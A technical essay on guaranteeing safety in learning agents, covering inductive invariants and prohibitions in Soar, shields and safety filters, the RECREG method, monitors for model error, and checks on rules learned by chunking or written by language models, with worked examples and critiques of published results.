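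Discounting can also make an agent avoid a goal that its designer wanted it to reach. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and that reward is discounted over 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery is now worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. If the robot can instead get 0.2 at every step by staying near its charger, staying there is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so it will stay more reliably as it learns better.

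A larger reward for delivery would fix this example, but the designer would have to know the distances in advance. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* instead proves directly that the agent meets its goal, without relying on the total reward. Its method splits a requirement to keep reaching certain states while avoiding others into a sequence of shorter tasks, and trains a policy for each. It then formally verifies that the combined policies meet the whole requirement indefinitely. That proof depends on what the policies have learned, so the designer would have to verify the combination again after any further training.

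## Computing rules that keep every learned choice safe

An inductive invariant guarantees safety for every weight setting, but so far the designer has had to guess one. For a finite model, a simple algorithm computes the largest inductive invariant and the prohibitions that enforce it. These prohibitions often apply earlier than hand-written ones. Programmers tend to prohibit an action at the moment of danger, when every other action may also lead to harm. For example, the alerting agent's rule against silence in the safety-critical range guarantees a warning, but the warning may come too late for the pilot to act on it.

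### Working backwards from harm

Suppose the pilot needs two readings' notice to take over from a failing sensor, and harm occurs if the error becomes safety-critical sooner than that. The agent also has a new operator, *snooze*, which promises the pilot that there will be no warning at the next reading. The error moves by at most one range per reading. If it becomes safety-critical when the pilot is prepared, the pilot switches to another sensor and the error is normal again. The model then has six states:

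| State | Operator | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| N: normal | stay silent | N, L1 |
| | snooze | N, S |
| L1: level 1, pilot not warned | warn | N, W |
| | stay silent | N, L1, L2 |
| S: level 1, warnings snoozed | stay silent | N, L1, L2 |
| L2: level 2, pilot not warned | warn | W, H |
| | stay silent | L1, L2, H |
| W: level 1 or 2, pilot warned | warn | N, W |
| | stay silent | N, W |
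| H: safety-critical, pilot unprepared | | |

The algorithm starts with the set X₀ of all states except H. In each round it keeps only the states with an operator that is sure to stay inside the current set:

Xₖ₊₁ = the states s in Xₖ for which some operator has all its possible next states in Xₖ.

- Round 1 removes L2, because both of its operators can lead to H.
- Round 2 removes S, because its only operator can lead to L2.
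- Round 3 removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with N, L1 and W.

The computation always stops, since every round except the last removes at least one state. The final set is the largest inductive invariant. From any removed state, an unlucky series of readings can lead to harm whatever the agent does.

The designer then prohibits every operator that can leave the final set. This rules out *snooze* in N and *stay silent* in L1. In W both operators are safe, so the learned weights decide. The prohibition for L1 looks like this in Soar:

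```
sp {level1*prohibit*silence
   (state <s> ^error level1 ^warned no ^snoozed no ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name stay-silent)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> ~)}
```

The plus sign matches a proposed operator and the tilde prohibits it. A programmer could easily have missed the prohibition on *snooze*, which applies while the sensor is working normally, three readings before any harm could occur.

Every state in the final set keeps at least one operator, so these prohibitions cannot cause an impasse as long as the model already includes all the other rules. If someone later adds a mute button that blocks warnings at level 1, the agent will have no operator left in L1, and the designer has to run the algorithm again. If the model does include all the rules, the run-inclusion argument applies, and the agent avoids H whatever it learns.

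### Shields and safety filters

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (AAAI 2018) describes how to compute a shield by the same kind of backward reasoning. The shield can act before the learner chooses, as a Soar prohibition does, by removing unsafe actions from the learner's options. It can also act afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Computing the rules requires a specification and a model of the environment. This model, called the safety abstraction, includes only the behaviour needed for the safety proof. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that designers often build it from pessimistic prior knowledge, which restricts the method to known environments or simple specifications. Some later shields accept a small probability of harm, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Others estimate the environment's behaviour from data.

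Control engineers use safety filters for the same purpose. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), designers compute shields on a finite abstraction but define filters directly on the original states, which are often continuous. Some filters simulate the system a few steps ahead, others slow its approach to the boundary of a known safe set, and others rely on a precomputed estimate of the largest safe set.

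### What a perfect filter costs

Oh and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions a filter does not limit what the agent can eventually achieve, although engineers commonly assume that it does and that it also slows learning. Their agent must avoid a set of failure states with probability 1. Ω\* is the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, like N, L1 and W above. An action is safe if all its possible next states lie in Ω\*. In every state in Ω\*, a perfect filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged.

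Apart from technical conditions on the state space, the theorem assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and stays the same over time;
- every training episode starts in Ω\*;
- the environment's probabilities and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

It makes three claims:

1. **Safety during training.** The agent never leaves Ω\*, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces along the way.
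2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
3. **Optimality.** If a learned policy comes within ε of the best value achievable behind the filter, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy.

The first claim follows by induction, as for any inductive invariant. The second holds because the environment and filter together form another ordinary decision process, so the existing convergence proofs apply. The third requires a perfect filter, meaning that the learner may propose any action and the filter maps these proposals onto exactly the set of safe actions. The best value over all proposals therefore equals the best value over all safe actions in every state.

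"No loss of performance" means no loss compared with the best *safe* policy, so a pilot who dislikes warnings at level 1 will still get them from the six-state agent. The convergence claim also requires the conditions of the original proofs, such as sufficient exploration and suitable learning rates, and Soar's constant learning rate of 0.3 is not suitable. If a pilot's preferences change, the reward assumption fails and the last two claims no longer apply, but the safety claim still holds because its proof does not depend on rewards.

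Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal between pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Computing an exact filter was infeasible, so they trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe, along with a fallback policy. One filter used only the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came nearly to a stop.

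With the simulation check, the car violated no constraint on either task in five training runs. With the network alone, it violated some, but less often than either of two learners without a filter. Both filtered learners ended with rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the car learned faster with the simulation check, probably because it wasted less time near the wall.

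The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps for one task and 150,000 for the other. Before that, the safety policy had trained for 2 million steps, and the paper does not report how often the car crashed during that time. An engineer would need a good simulator for this earlier stage, because those crashes would be unacceptable on a real vehicle.

### RECREG and properties that depend on history

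Some requirements depend on more than the current state. The earlier limit on silence at level 2, for example, depends on how many times the agent has recently been silent. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise every violation from the run so far. The automaton for the limit on silence needs four states, which represent no recent silences, one, two, and a violation. Adding the automaton's state to the environment's state reduces the requirement to never entering a bad state, so the methods above apply.

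Goodall and Belardinelli propose RECREG, which enforces regular properties up to a permitted risk ε. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. At step t, the task policy proposes an action. RECREG calculates or estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the property if it takes this action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a limit εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

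Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the total risk is at most ε if the limits εₜ add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. The proof omits a case in which the risk can be almost twice as high. Suppose ε = 0.1, with limits of 0.05 for each of the first two steps and 0 afterwards. In the first state, every action causes a violation with probability 0.099, so RECREG rejects the proposed action and the backup policy acts instead, with the same risk. If no violation occurs, the agent reaches a state where the backup policy would be perfectly safe, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.049. RECREG permits it, and the total risk is 0.099 + 0.901 × 0.049, or about 0.143. The proof includes the limits for permitted actions but leaves out the risk from the backup policy's earlier actions. The designer can restore the guarantee by requiring the backup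 policy's initial risk plus the sum of all the limits to be at most ε.

RECREG has three modes. The exact mode knows the transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from observed transitions, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. In all of them, the task policy learns from a modified Q-learning target:

- r + γ × max Q(next) if RECREG currently permits the action;
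- 0 if it does not.

Under the convergence lemma, the Q-values converge with probability 1 to those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. The lemma requires non-negative, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, learning rates that meet the two standard conditions, and infinitely many updates for every state-action pair. The check must also misjudge each pair only finitely many times. After the last mistake, the update rule is ordinary Q-learning on a fixed problem, and the effect of the earlier mistakes fades. The problem stays fixed only if the limit εₜ is constant. A constant limit suits episodes of a fixed length T, with a limit of ε/T per step, but an endless run needs limits that shrink towards 0.

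The condition on mistakes is hard to meet without a known model. To show that the check eventually becomes correct, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous actions the check is supposed to block. Their guarantee for the model-based mode also requires a great deal of data. In one test environment, a grid with 400 states, the permitted risk is 0.05 over 400 steps, or 0.000125 per step, and the check looks 4 steps ahead. The required number of visits to each state-action pair scales with (4 / 0.000125)² × 400, which is about 400 billion before constants and logarithms.

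The experiments show how much knowing the model matters. These are the results for a small version of Pacman with a required safety probability of 0.99:

| Method | Average return | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a shield | 0.989 | 0.396 |
| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 0.984 |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 0.894 |

The agent was safe and lost no reward when it had a known model, but without one it either lost nearly all its reward or missed the safety requirement by a wide margin.

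Both modes without a known model met the requirement in all four environments where it was 0.95 or 0.96. In the five environments where it was 0.99, they met it in two of ten cases, and only two of the eight misses were within the reported margin of error. These results, from Goodall and Belardinelli's tables, are less favourable than their statement that the two modes met the requirement in almost all cases.

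The exact mode also scored higher than ProbShield, another method that is given the transition probabilities, in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. In one grid world, the scores were 26.3 and 19.0. ProbShield divides the permitted risk among the possible next states, which preserves the best policy in theory but gives the learner a much larger set of actions to explore.

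For tasks with images as input, RECREG estimates the risk with a learned model of the environment. In the Atari game Seaquest, one requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG reduced the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 and averaged a score of 2,700, compared with 2,440 for the unshielded learner. The formal guarantee does not apply here, because episodes could last up to 27,000 steps. Over that many steps, the risk limit of 0.01 per step adds up to 270, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

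### Which action gets the credit

When a filter replaces an action, the learner can assign the reward to the action it proposed or to the one the agent executed. Suppose the learner proposes silence in state L1, the filter substitutes a warning, and the pilot approves. With all weights at 0, the update raises the weight for silence to 0.3 if the reward goes to the proposed action, or the weight for the warning to 0.3 if it goes to the executed action.

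This is consistent, though it looks wrong, because proposing silence in L1 behind the filter really does produce a warning and the pilot's approval. Oh and colleagues' theorem uses this credit assignment, so it requires the same filter after training. Without the filter, the agent would follow its learned preference and stay silent.

If the executed action gets the credit, the weights reflect what each action does, but the learner gets no feedback on its rejected proposals. Suppose the pilot dislikes the warning, so the warning's weight falls to −0.3 while the weight for silence stays at 0. A greedy learner then proposes silence at every visit to L1, and the filter always overrides it. In control systems, such repeated overrides can make the vehicle swing back and forth.

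The choice also determines which actions belong in the maximum of the Q-learning update. If the proposed action gets the credit, the maximum should cover all actions, because each Q-value already includes the effect of the filter. If the executed action gets the credit, it should cover only the permitted actions. Suppose the weight for silence in L1 had reached 5 before the designer added the prohibition, and the weight for warning is 0.5. An operator with a Q-value of 0 leads to L1 with no reward. Its Q-value rises by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135 if the maximum covers only permitted actions, but by 0.3 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.35 if it includes silence. This error would persist because the agent never tries silence in L1 again, so it never corrects the 5.

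Soar assigns credit to the operator it executes, so its update must use the narrower maximum. The 2012 kernel does this, although the manual gives the broader formula. The problem does not arise with Sarsa, Soar's default.

RECREG sets the value of a rejected action to 0 and takes the maximum over all actions. This works only if rewards are never negative, since 0 could otherwise be higher than the value of every permitted action. The alerting agent's rewards of −1 would break it, though adding 1 to the reward at every decision would fix this without changing which policy is best. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments penalises an action with −1, and they do not mention any such adjustment.

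Another proposal is to penalise the learner for each rejected action. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) tried this with a learner that works from images in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The penalties lowered its overall performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests including the safety margin of each decision in the reward, so that the learner would get feedback as it approaches the limit, before the filter has to intervene. A Soar agent with symbolic prohibitions needs neither remedy, because it never selects a prohibited operator.

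### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees depend on the model being accurate. The six-state proof fails, for example, if the error can jump straight from normal to safety-critical. If this jump is added to the model, the algorithm removes N and L2 in the first round and everything else in the second, because L1, S and W can all lead back to N. No set of rules can protect this pilot from a sudden failure, so the designer would have to change the system itself, for example by adding an automatic switch to another sensor.

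Fulton and Platzer reply that the agent can check its model as it runs with their second monitor, which compares each observed step with the model. As long as every step has fitted the model, the agent is in a safe state, so harm can occur only if the monitor flags at least one step.

The flag may come too late. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. It may accelerate only if

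2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv),

where d is the distance to the sign, v the speed, A the acceleration, b the braking rate and τ the time between decisions. With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and τ = 1 s, the car needs at least 69.4 m. Suppose it is 70 m away and accelerates. One second later it is 49 m away at 22 m/s and needs 48.4 m to stop, as planned.

But if the car's brakes are worn and manage only 4 m/s², it needs 60.5 m to stop and will pass the sign by 11.5 m. Until now the car has only accelerated, as the model predicted. The monitor can detect the fault only once the car brakes, by which time it is too late to avoid passing the sign. If the designer had assumed brakes of 4 m/s² from the start, the car would have been allowed to accelerate only with at least 81.5 m left, so it would not have accelerated here and would have stopped in time. However, a car with good brakes would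 then sometimes have to slow down earlier than necessary.

After a mismatch, the agent is still guaranteed to have been safe up to that step. If it is still inside the invariant set and all later steps fit the model, the induction restarts from its current state and the agent stays safe. Outside the set, there is no guarantee. Fulton and Platzer's agent then stops pursuing its usual reward and tries to learn its way back to a state that the model covers by reducing the distance between what it observes and what the model predicts. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that this seems to work well when the errors are small and intermittent, but that it is not very principled.

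Mitsch describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a formal model into monitors fast enough to run during operation, with a proof linking them to the original safety proof. He proposes comparing the agent's safety margins in operation with those in training. Shrinking margins could give an earlier warning of unfamiliar conditions, while the agent still has time to react. This is still a research proposal, and it would not have helped with the worn brakes, because the car's margin looked normal until it braked.

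The designer can also start with several models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the guarantees to this case, with the agent discarding models that its observations contradict as it runs. If the agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, it stays safe as long as one of them is correct. With one model for good brakes and another for worn ones, the car would keep to the 81.5 m limit until it had braked once and ruled out one model. The guarantee fails if the real brakes match neither model.

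A monitor also depends on accurate inputs. Fulton and colleagues point out that the car has to find the stop sign in a camera image, while the proof assumes the sign's position is known. Their learner locates objects by comparing the image with stored templates, but they do not prove that this method is reliable. If the alerting agent mistakes a level 2 error for level 1, it applies the rules for the wrong state, and the monitor may not detect the mistake.

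### Too many prohibitions and too many states

The safe-set algorithm treats every possible next state alike, however unlikely it is. It prohibits silence in L1 even if the error almost never rises to level 2. Limiting the probability of harm instead gives the agent more freedom. With the figures used earlier, an error at level 1 rises to level 2 with probability 0.4 after a silence, and then becomes safety-critical with probability 0.1 despite a warning. One silence in L1, followed only by warnings, therefore carries a risk of 0.04. If the permitted risk for the whole flight is 0.05, the agent can stay silent in L1 once. If RECREG divided the 0.05 equally over 100 decisions, each would have a limit of 0.0005, and the agent could never stay silent in L1. Goodall and Belardinelli say that equal division is typically too conservative.

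Errors in the risk estimate can also make a shield too strict. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but it also reduced the average return from 20.6 to 7.9. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a perfect filter. As Mitsch notes, even a perfect filter limits learning to options that someone has already modelled and verified. The agent therefore can't discover a safe manoeuvre that the model leaves out.

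The number of states is the other practical limit. Each round of the safe-set algorithm examines every move in the model, which is quick for a thousand states. But six continuous quantities, each divided into 100 steps, give 10¹² combinations. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at about six continuous dimensions, while the observations in their driving tasks had 40 and 72. Regular properties multiply the states further. The automaton for one grid-world requirement had 22 states, which made the combined model 22 times as large.

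Checking actions during operation avoids computing the whole safe set in advance, but it takes time at each decision. On the small Pacman game, RECREG's exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps per second. The model-based mode ran at about 250 when it calculated the risk exactly, and 27 when it estimated the risk from 10,000 simulated runs. The slowest rate would be fast enough for an agent that reads a sensor once per second, but probably not for one that stabilises a drone.

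A Soar programmer can often keep the model small by including only what affects safety. The six-state model leaves out the aircraft's altitude, speed and route, because none of them affects how much notice the pilot gets. The resulting prohibition for L1 is a single rule that applies at every altitude and speed.

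## Learning that changes the rules themselves

The run-inclusion argument assumes a fixed set of rules, but two of Soar's learning mechanisms add rules while the agent runs. Rule templates add rules that only give operators numeric preferences, while chunking can add rules that propose, prohibit or rank operators. Language models can now write Soar rules too.

### Rule templates

A rule template is a learnable rule with variables in it. When the template matches, Soar replaces the variables with the values it finds and stores the result as a new learnable rule. Soar's manual gives the example of a grid with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and four moves, which would need 4 million rules if they were all written in advance. A template creates rules only for the cells the agent reaches.

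Like every learnable rule, these rules only attach numbers, so they don't change the candidate set in any state. Properties 1 and 2 therefore still hold, no matter how many of these rules the template adds.

A template can still turn a tie impasse into a choice, for example by supplying the number that *flash a light* lacked at level 2. A model that lets the agent pick any tied operator already allows that choice, but a proof that the agent always deliberates before flashing the light would fail.

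Properties that depend on the weights are easier to break. Suppose a template tests the sensor's exact reading instead of its range, and new weights start at 0. A Boltzmann agent that has learned to warn with probability 0.98 at a reading of 9.3 will warn with probability 0.5 the first time it sees 9.4, so property 3 fails at every new reading. A template can also copy a new weight's starting value from working memory. If that value were 500, the weight would start far outside the range of −10 to 10, and the earlier minimum probability for each operator would no longer hold.

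### Chunking

Through chunking, a Soar agent learns new rules from the work it does in a substate. When that work produces a result for the main state, such as a preference that breaks a tie, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it. The facts those rules tested in the main state become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes its action. According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, chunking is off by default. When it is on, Soar adds each chunk to the agent's rules immediately.

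The manual calls a chunk correct if it produces exactly the results the substate would have produced. If the designer's model already includes the substate and its results, a correct chunk mainly makes the agent faster. But a chunk may be over-general, meaning it applies in situations where the original problem-solving would never have happened.

Suppose the programmer restricts the alerting agent's learnable rules to times when the radio is free. While an air traffic controller is speaking, *warn* and *stay silent* have no numbers, so they tie at levels 1 and 2. In the substate, a rule prohibits *warn* because a spoken warning would drown out the controller. The rule does not test the error range, since the tie arises only at levels 1 and 2 anyway. Soar then learns this chunk:

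```
sp {chunk*radio-busy*prohibit*warn
   (state <s> ^radio busy ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name warn)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> ~)}
```

The chunk also matches in the safety-critical range, where a hand-written rule prohibits silence. When the radio is busy, the agent now has no operator left, so property 1 fails. The proof was correct for the original rules, and the decision at level 1 was sensible.

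Soar has some safeguards. It rejects a chunk if the substate relied on an operator that the agent selected at random or by numeric preferences, because another run might have produced a different result. Chunking therefore cannot turn a learned ranking in a substate into a permanent rule. Other safeguards are off by default. For example, chunks from reasoning that depended on something being absent from the substate can be over-general, but Soar normally accepts them because rejecting them would prevent all chunking in some agents. None of these safeguards compares a chunk with the designer's invariants.

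### A drone that learned to prefer shorter timers

*Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, 2021) verifies a Soar agent that had learned by chunking. The agent controls a drone that loses its radio link, an example Neogi also used with a partly different team in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*. Over an unpopulated area, the drone descends and keeps its course. Over a populated area, it returns to base if the link has not come back within a minute. Over a lightly populated area, two procedures apply, one with a 1-minute timer and the other with an 8-minute timer. This overlap gave the agent something to learn, subject to the requirement that the drone not fly over a populated area without a link for more than a minute.

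The agent learned to use timers of 2 and 4 minutes and to prefer shorter ones. One chunk makes the 2-minute timer better than the 4-minute timer whenever rules propose both. This is a symbolic preference, so it removes the 4-minute timer from the candidate set instead of making it less likely to be chosen. Creating a new timer is the riskier change because it gives the agent an option it did not have. The paper doesn't show how the agent learned to do this, because its listing for the 4-minute timer is identical to the one for the preference.

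After the learning, Neogi and colleagues translated the agent, including its learned rules, into Uppaal and verified six requirements. Five concerned the procedures, such as starting a timer when the link drops. The sixth requirement was that ties occur and that the agent resolves them with the best learned solution. Checking its two parts averaged 1.2 and 20.9 seconds on a laptop.

These results apply to the rules the agent had at the time. The paper says the search also covers "potential learning behavior", but does not explain how the model represents chunks that the agent has yet to learn. None of the six requirements directly states the one-minute limit. The closest one requires the drone to turn back in an emergency, such as when the one-minute timer has expired over a populated area. Yet one of the printed rules proposes a two-minute timer when the area is fully populated or is about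 to be. If the agent selects that timer when the drone is already over a populated area, the drone could exceed the limit. A separate query about time spent over populated areas would show whether this can happen.

### Rules written by a language model

A chunk summarises reasoning that the agent's existing rules carried out, but a language model can write a rule with no such basis. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a plain description of a task into Soar rules. The system runs the rules in Soar, and a language-model critic uses the record of the run to suggest improvements for the next round.

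They tested it on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring out 1 litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. A run counted as a failure if it had not reached the goal after 500,000 decisions.

| Method | Success rate | Average decisions when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
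| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14.1 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 15.8 |

The shortest possible solutions average 8 decisions. Without an example, neither language model produced any working rules. Removing the critic lowered NL2GenSym's success rate by 23 percentage points. The hand-written rules were deliberately simple, so the table does not show that the system outperforms an expert.

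A successful run does not verify a strategy, because it follows only one path. One of the generated strategies prohibited moves to states the agent had already visited. In the puzzle with 5-litre and 3-litre jugs, such a rule can trap an agent. Suppose the agent fills the large jug, pours from it into the small one, empties the large jug and fills it again. Both jugs are now full, and emptying either one leads to a state the agent has already visited, so it has no permitted move. If other preferences make this path unlikely, many runs could miss it. Even after 100 successful runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A model checker could easily search a puzzle this small completely, but Yuan and colleagues did not use one.

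### Freezing, admitting or verifying again

The simplest way to keep a guarantee is to freeze the rules after verification and let only the weights change. The agent can still learn new rules before verification. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* takes this approach, verifying rules learned offline before they are put into operation. But with its rules frozen, the agent has to repeat the same reasoning whenever it reaches the same impasse.

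Even with chunking off, a Soar agent's rules can change as it runs. Soar builds a temporary rule, called a justification, to support each result of a substate, and removes the rule when its conditions stop matching. If the proposal for *warn* remained in place as the error rose from level 1 to safety-critical, a justification could keep the radio prohibition in force. The verified model therefore has to include what substates can do.

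A more flexible policy admits a new rule only if it preserves the inductive invariant J. For a rule that adds only preferences, the check has three steps:

1. Find the states in J where the new rule matches.
2. Recompute the candidate set in each of them.
3. Admit the rule if every set still has at least one operator and no operator in it can lead out of J.

A learned rule changes nothing in states where it does not match, so checking only the states where it does match can be much faster than a full verification. A rule that changes working memory needs a wider check, because it may cause other rules to match.

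For the alerting agent, the invariants are properties 1 and 2. Adding the radio doubles the four error ranges to eight situations. Let the harmless rule prohibit warnings at level 1 while the radio is busy, and let the harmful rule be the chunk above, which prohibits them at every level. The four situations with a busy radio then look like this:

| Sensor error | Original candidates | With the harmless rule | With the harmful rule |
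|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | stay silent | stay silent | stay silent |
| Level 1 | warn, stay silent | stay silent | stay silent |
| Level 2 | warn, stay silent | warn, stay silent | stay silent |
| Safety-critical | warn | warn | none |

The harmless rule matches in one situation, where it leaves an operator that the model already allowed. Every run of the new agent is therefore also a run of the old model, so the check accepts the rule. The check rejects the harmful rule because the set in the last row is empty.

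A rule is harmless only relative to particular invariants. In the six-state model of the previous section, the agent must warn at level 1 to give the pilot enough notice, so the "harmless" rule would leave the agent without an operator. The check also does not cover liveness. It would admit a rule that prohibits warnings at level 2 while the radio is busy, even though property 4 would fail if the radio stayed busy.

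Prohibiting one operator can make another one selectable, so checking whether a rule adds or removes options is not enough. Suppose the programmer had excluded silence in the safety-critical range by making *warn* better than *stay silent*, instead of prohibiting silence. If a new rule then prohibited *warn*, Soar would select silence. Rules can also be harmful only in combination. If one chunk prohibits warning at level 1 and another prohibits silence there, each passes alone, but together they leave no operator to select. The designer therefore has to check each new rule against all those already admitted.

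Soar has no built-in point at which to run this check, and a new chunk can match other facts in working memory immediately. It is safer to let a copy of the agent learn in a simulator and transfer only the rules that pass the check.

The third policy is to verify the whole program again, as Neogi and colleagues did after learning. This takes longer, and the agent has to use its old rules in the meantime, but full verification can cover liveness and allow useful rules that the admission check would reject. For example, the six-state model's invariant excludes level 2 with an unwarned pilot, because both operators available in that state can lead to harm. A new operator that switches to a working sensor could make that state safe. The agent could then stay silent at level 1 without risk, but a check against the old invariant would still forbid staying silent.

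### Repairing a controller that fails

If verification fails, the designer may be able to repair the agent instead of discarding what it has learned. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each.

ReachECO calculates step by step which states the controlled system could reach, including some extra states so that it misses none. If this set contains an unsafe state, the method searches for a different action just before the failure. If no action there helps, it goes back another step and searches for a longer safe continuation. To avoid a crash, for instance, a car may need to brake several seconds earlier. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment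 that satisfies all the repairs. ReachECO then changes only the affected cells and continues the verification.

Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- **Soundness:** if ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the verified number of steps, or forever if the reachable set stops growing.
- **Termination:** with finitely many cells, actions and steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if one exists, ReachECO eventually returns a controller or "unknown".
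- **Relative completeness:** if some controller with the same cells and actions passes the approximate safety analysis, an exhaustive search will find a safe one.

Exhaustive search is usually too slow, so in practice ReachECO tries a limited selection of actions and may miss a repair.

In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds per controller when it was given only the definition of a crash. When it was also given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Another repair method, which retrained the same kind of controller using the same information, took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells.

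In a docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another needed no changes. In a task where a car avoids obstacles, the original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed. Kresse and colleagues note that the simulations may have missed a rare collision, or that the collision may have existed only in the approximation. All three tasks involve few dimensions, and the researchers name scaling to larger systems as the main challenge.

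The same idea could fix the harmful radio chunk, but only if the designer edits the chunk itself. Adding a second rule that requires *warn* in the safety-critical range would not override the prohibition, because Soar treats the contradiction as a constraint failure. Restricting the chunk to level 1 turns it into the harmless rule, which passes the check.

Unlike a Soar prohibition, a ReachECO patch may not remain valid after further learning. The patch adds a fixed correction to the controller's output. If the output in a cell is 2 and the correction is −5, the result is −3. If further training raises the output to 4, the result becomes −1, which the original verification did not cover.
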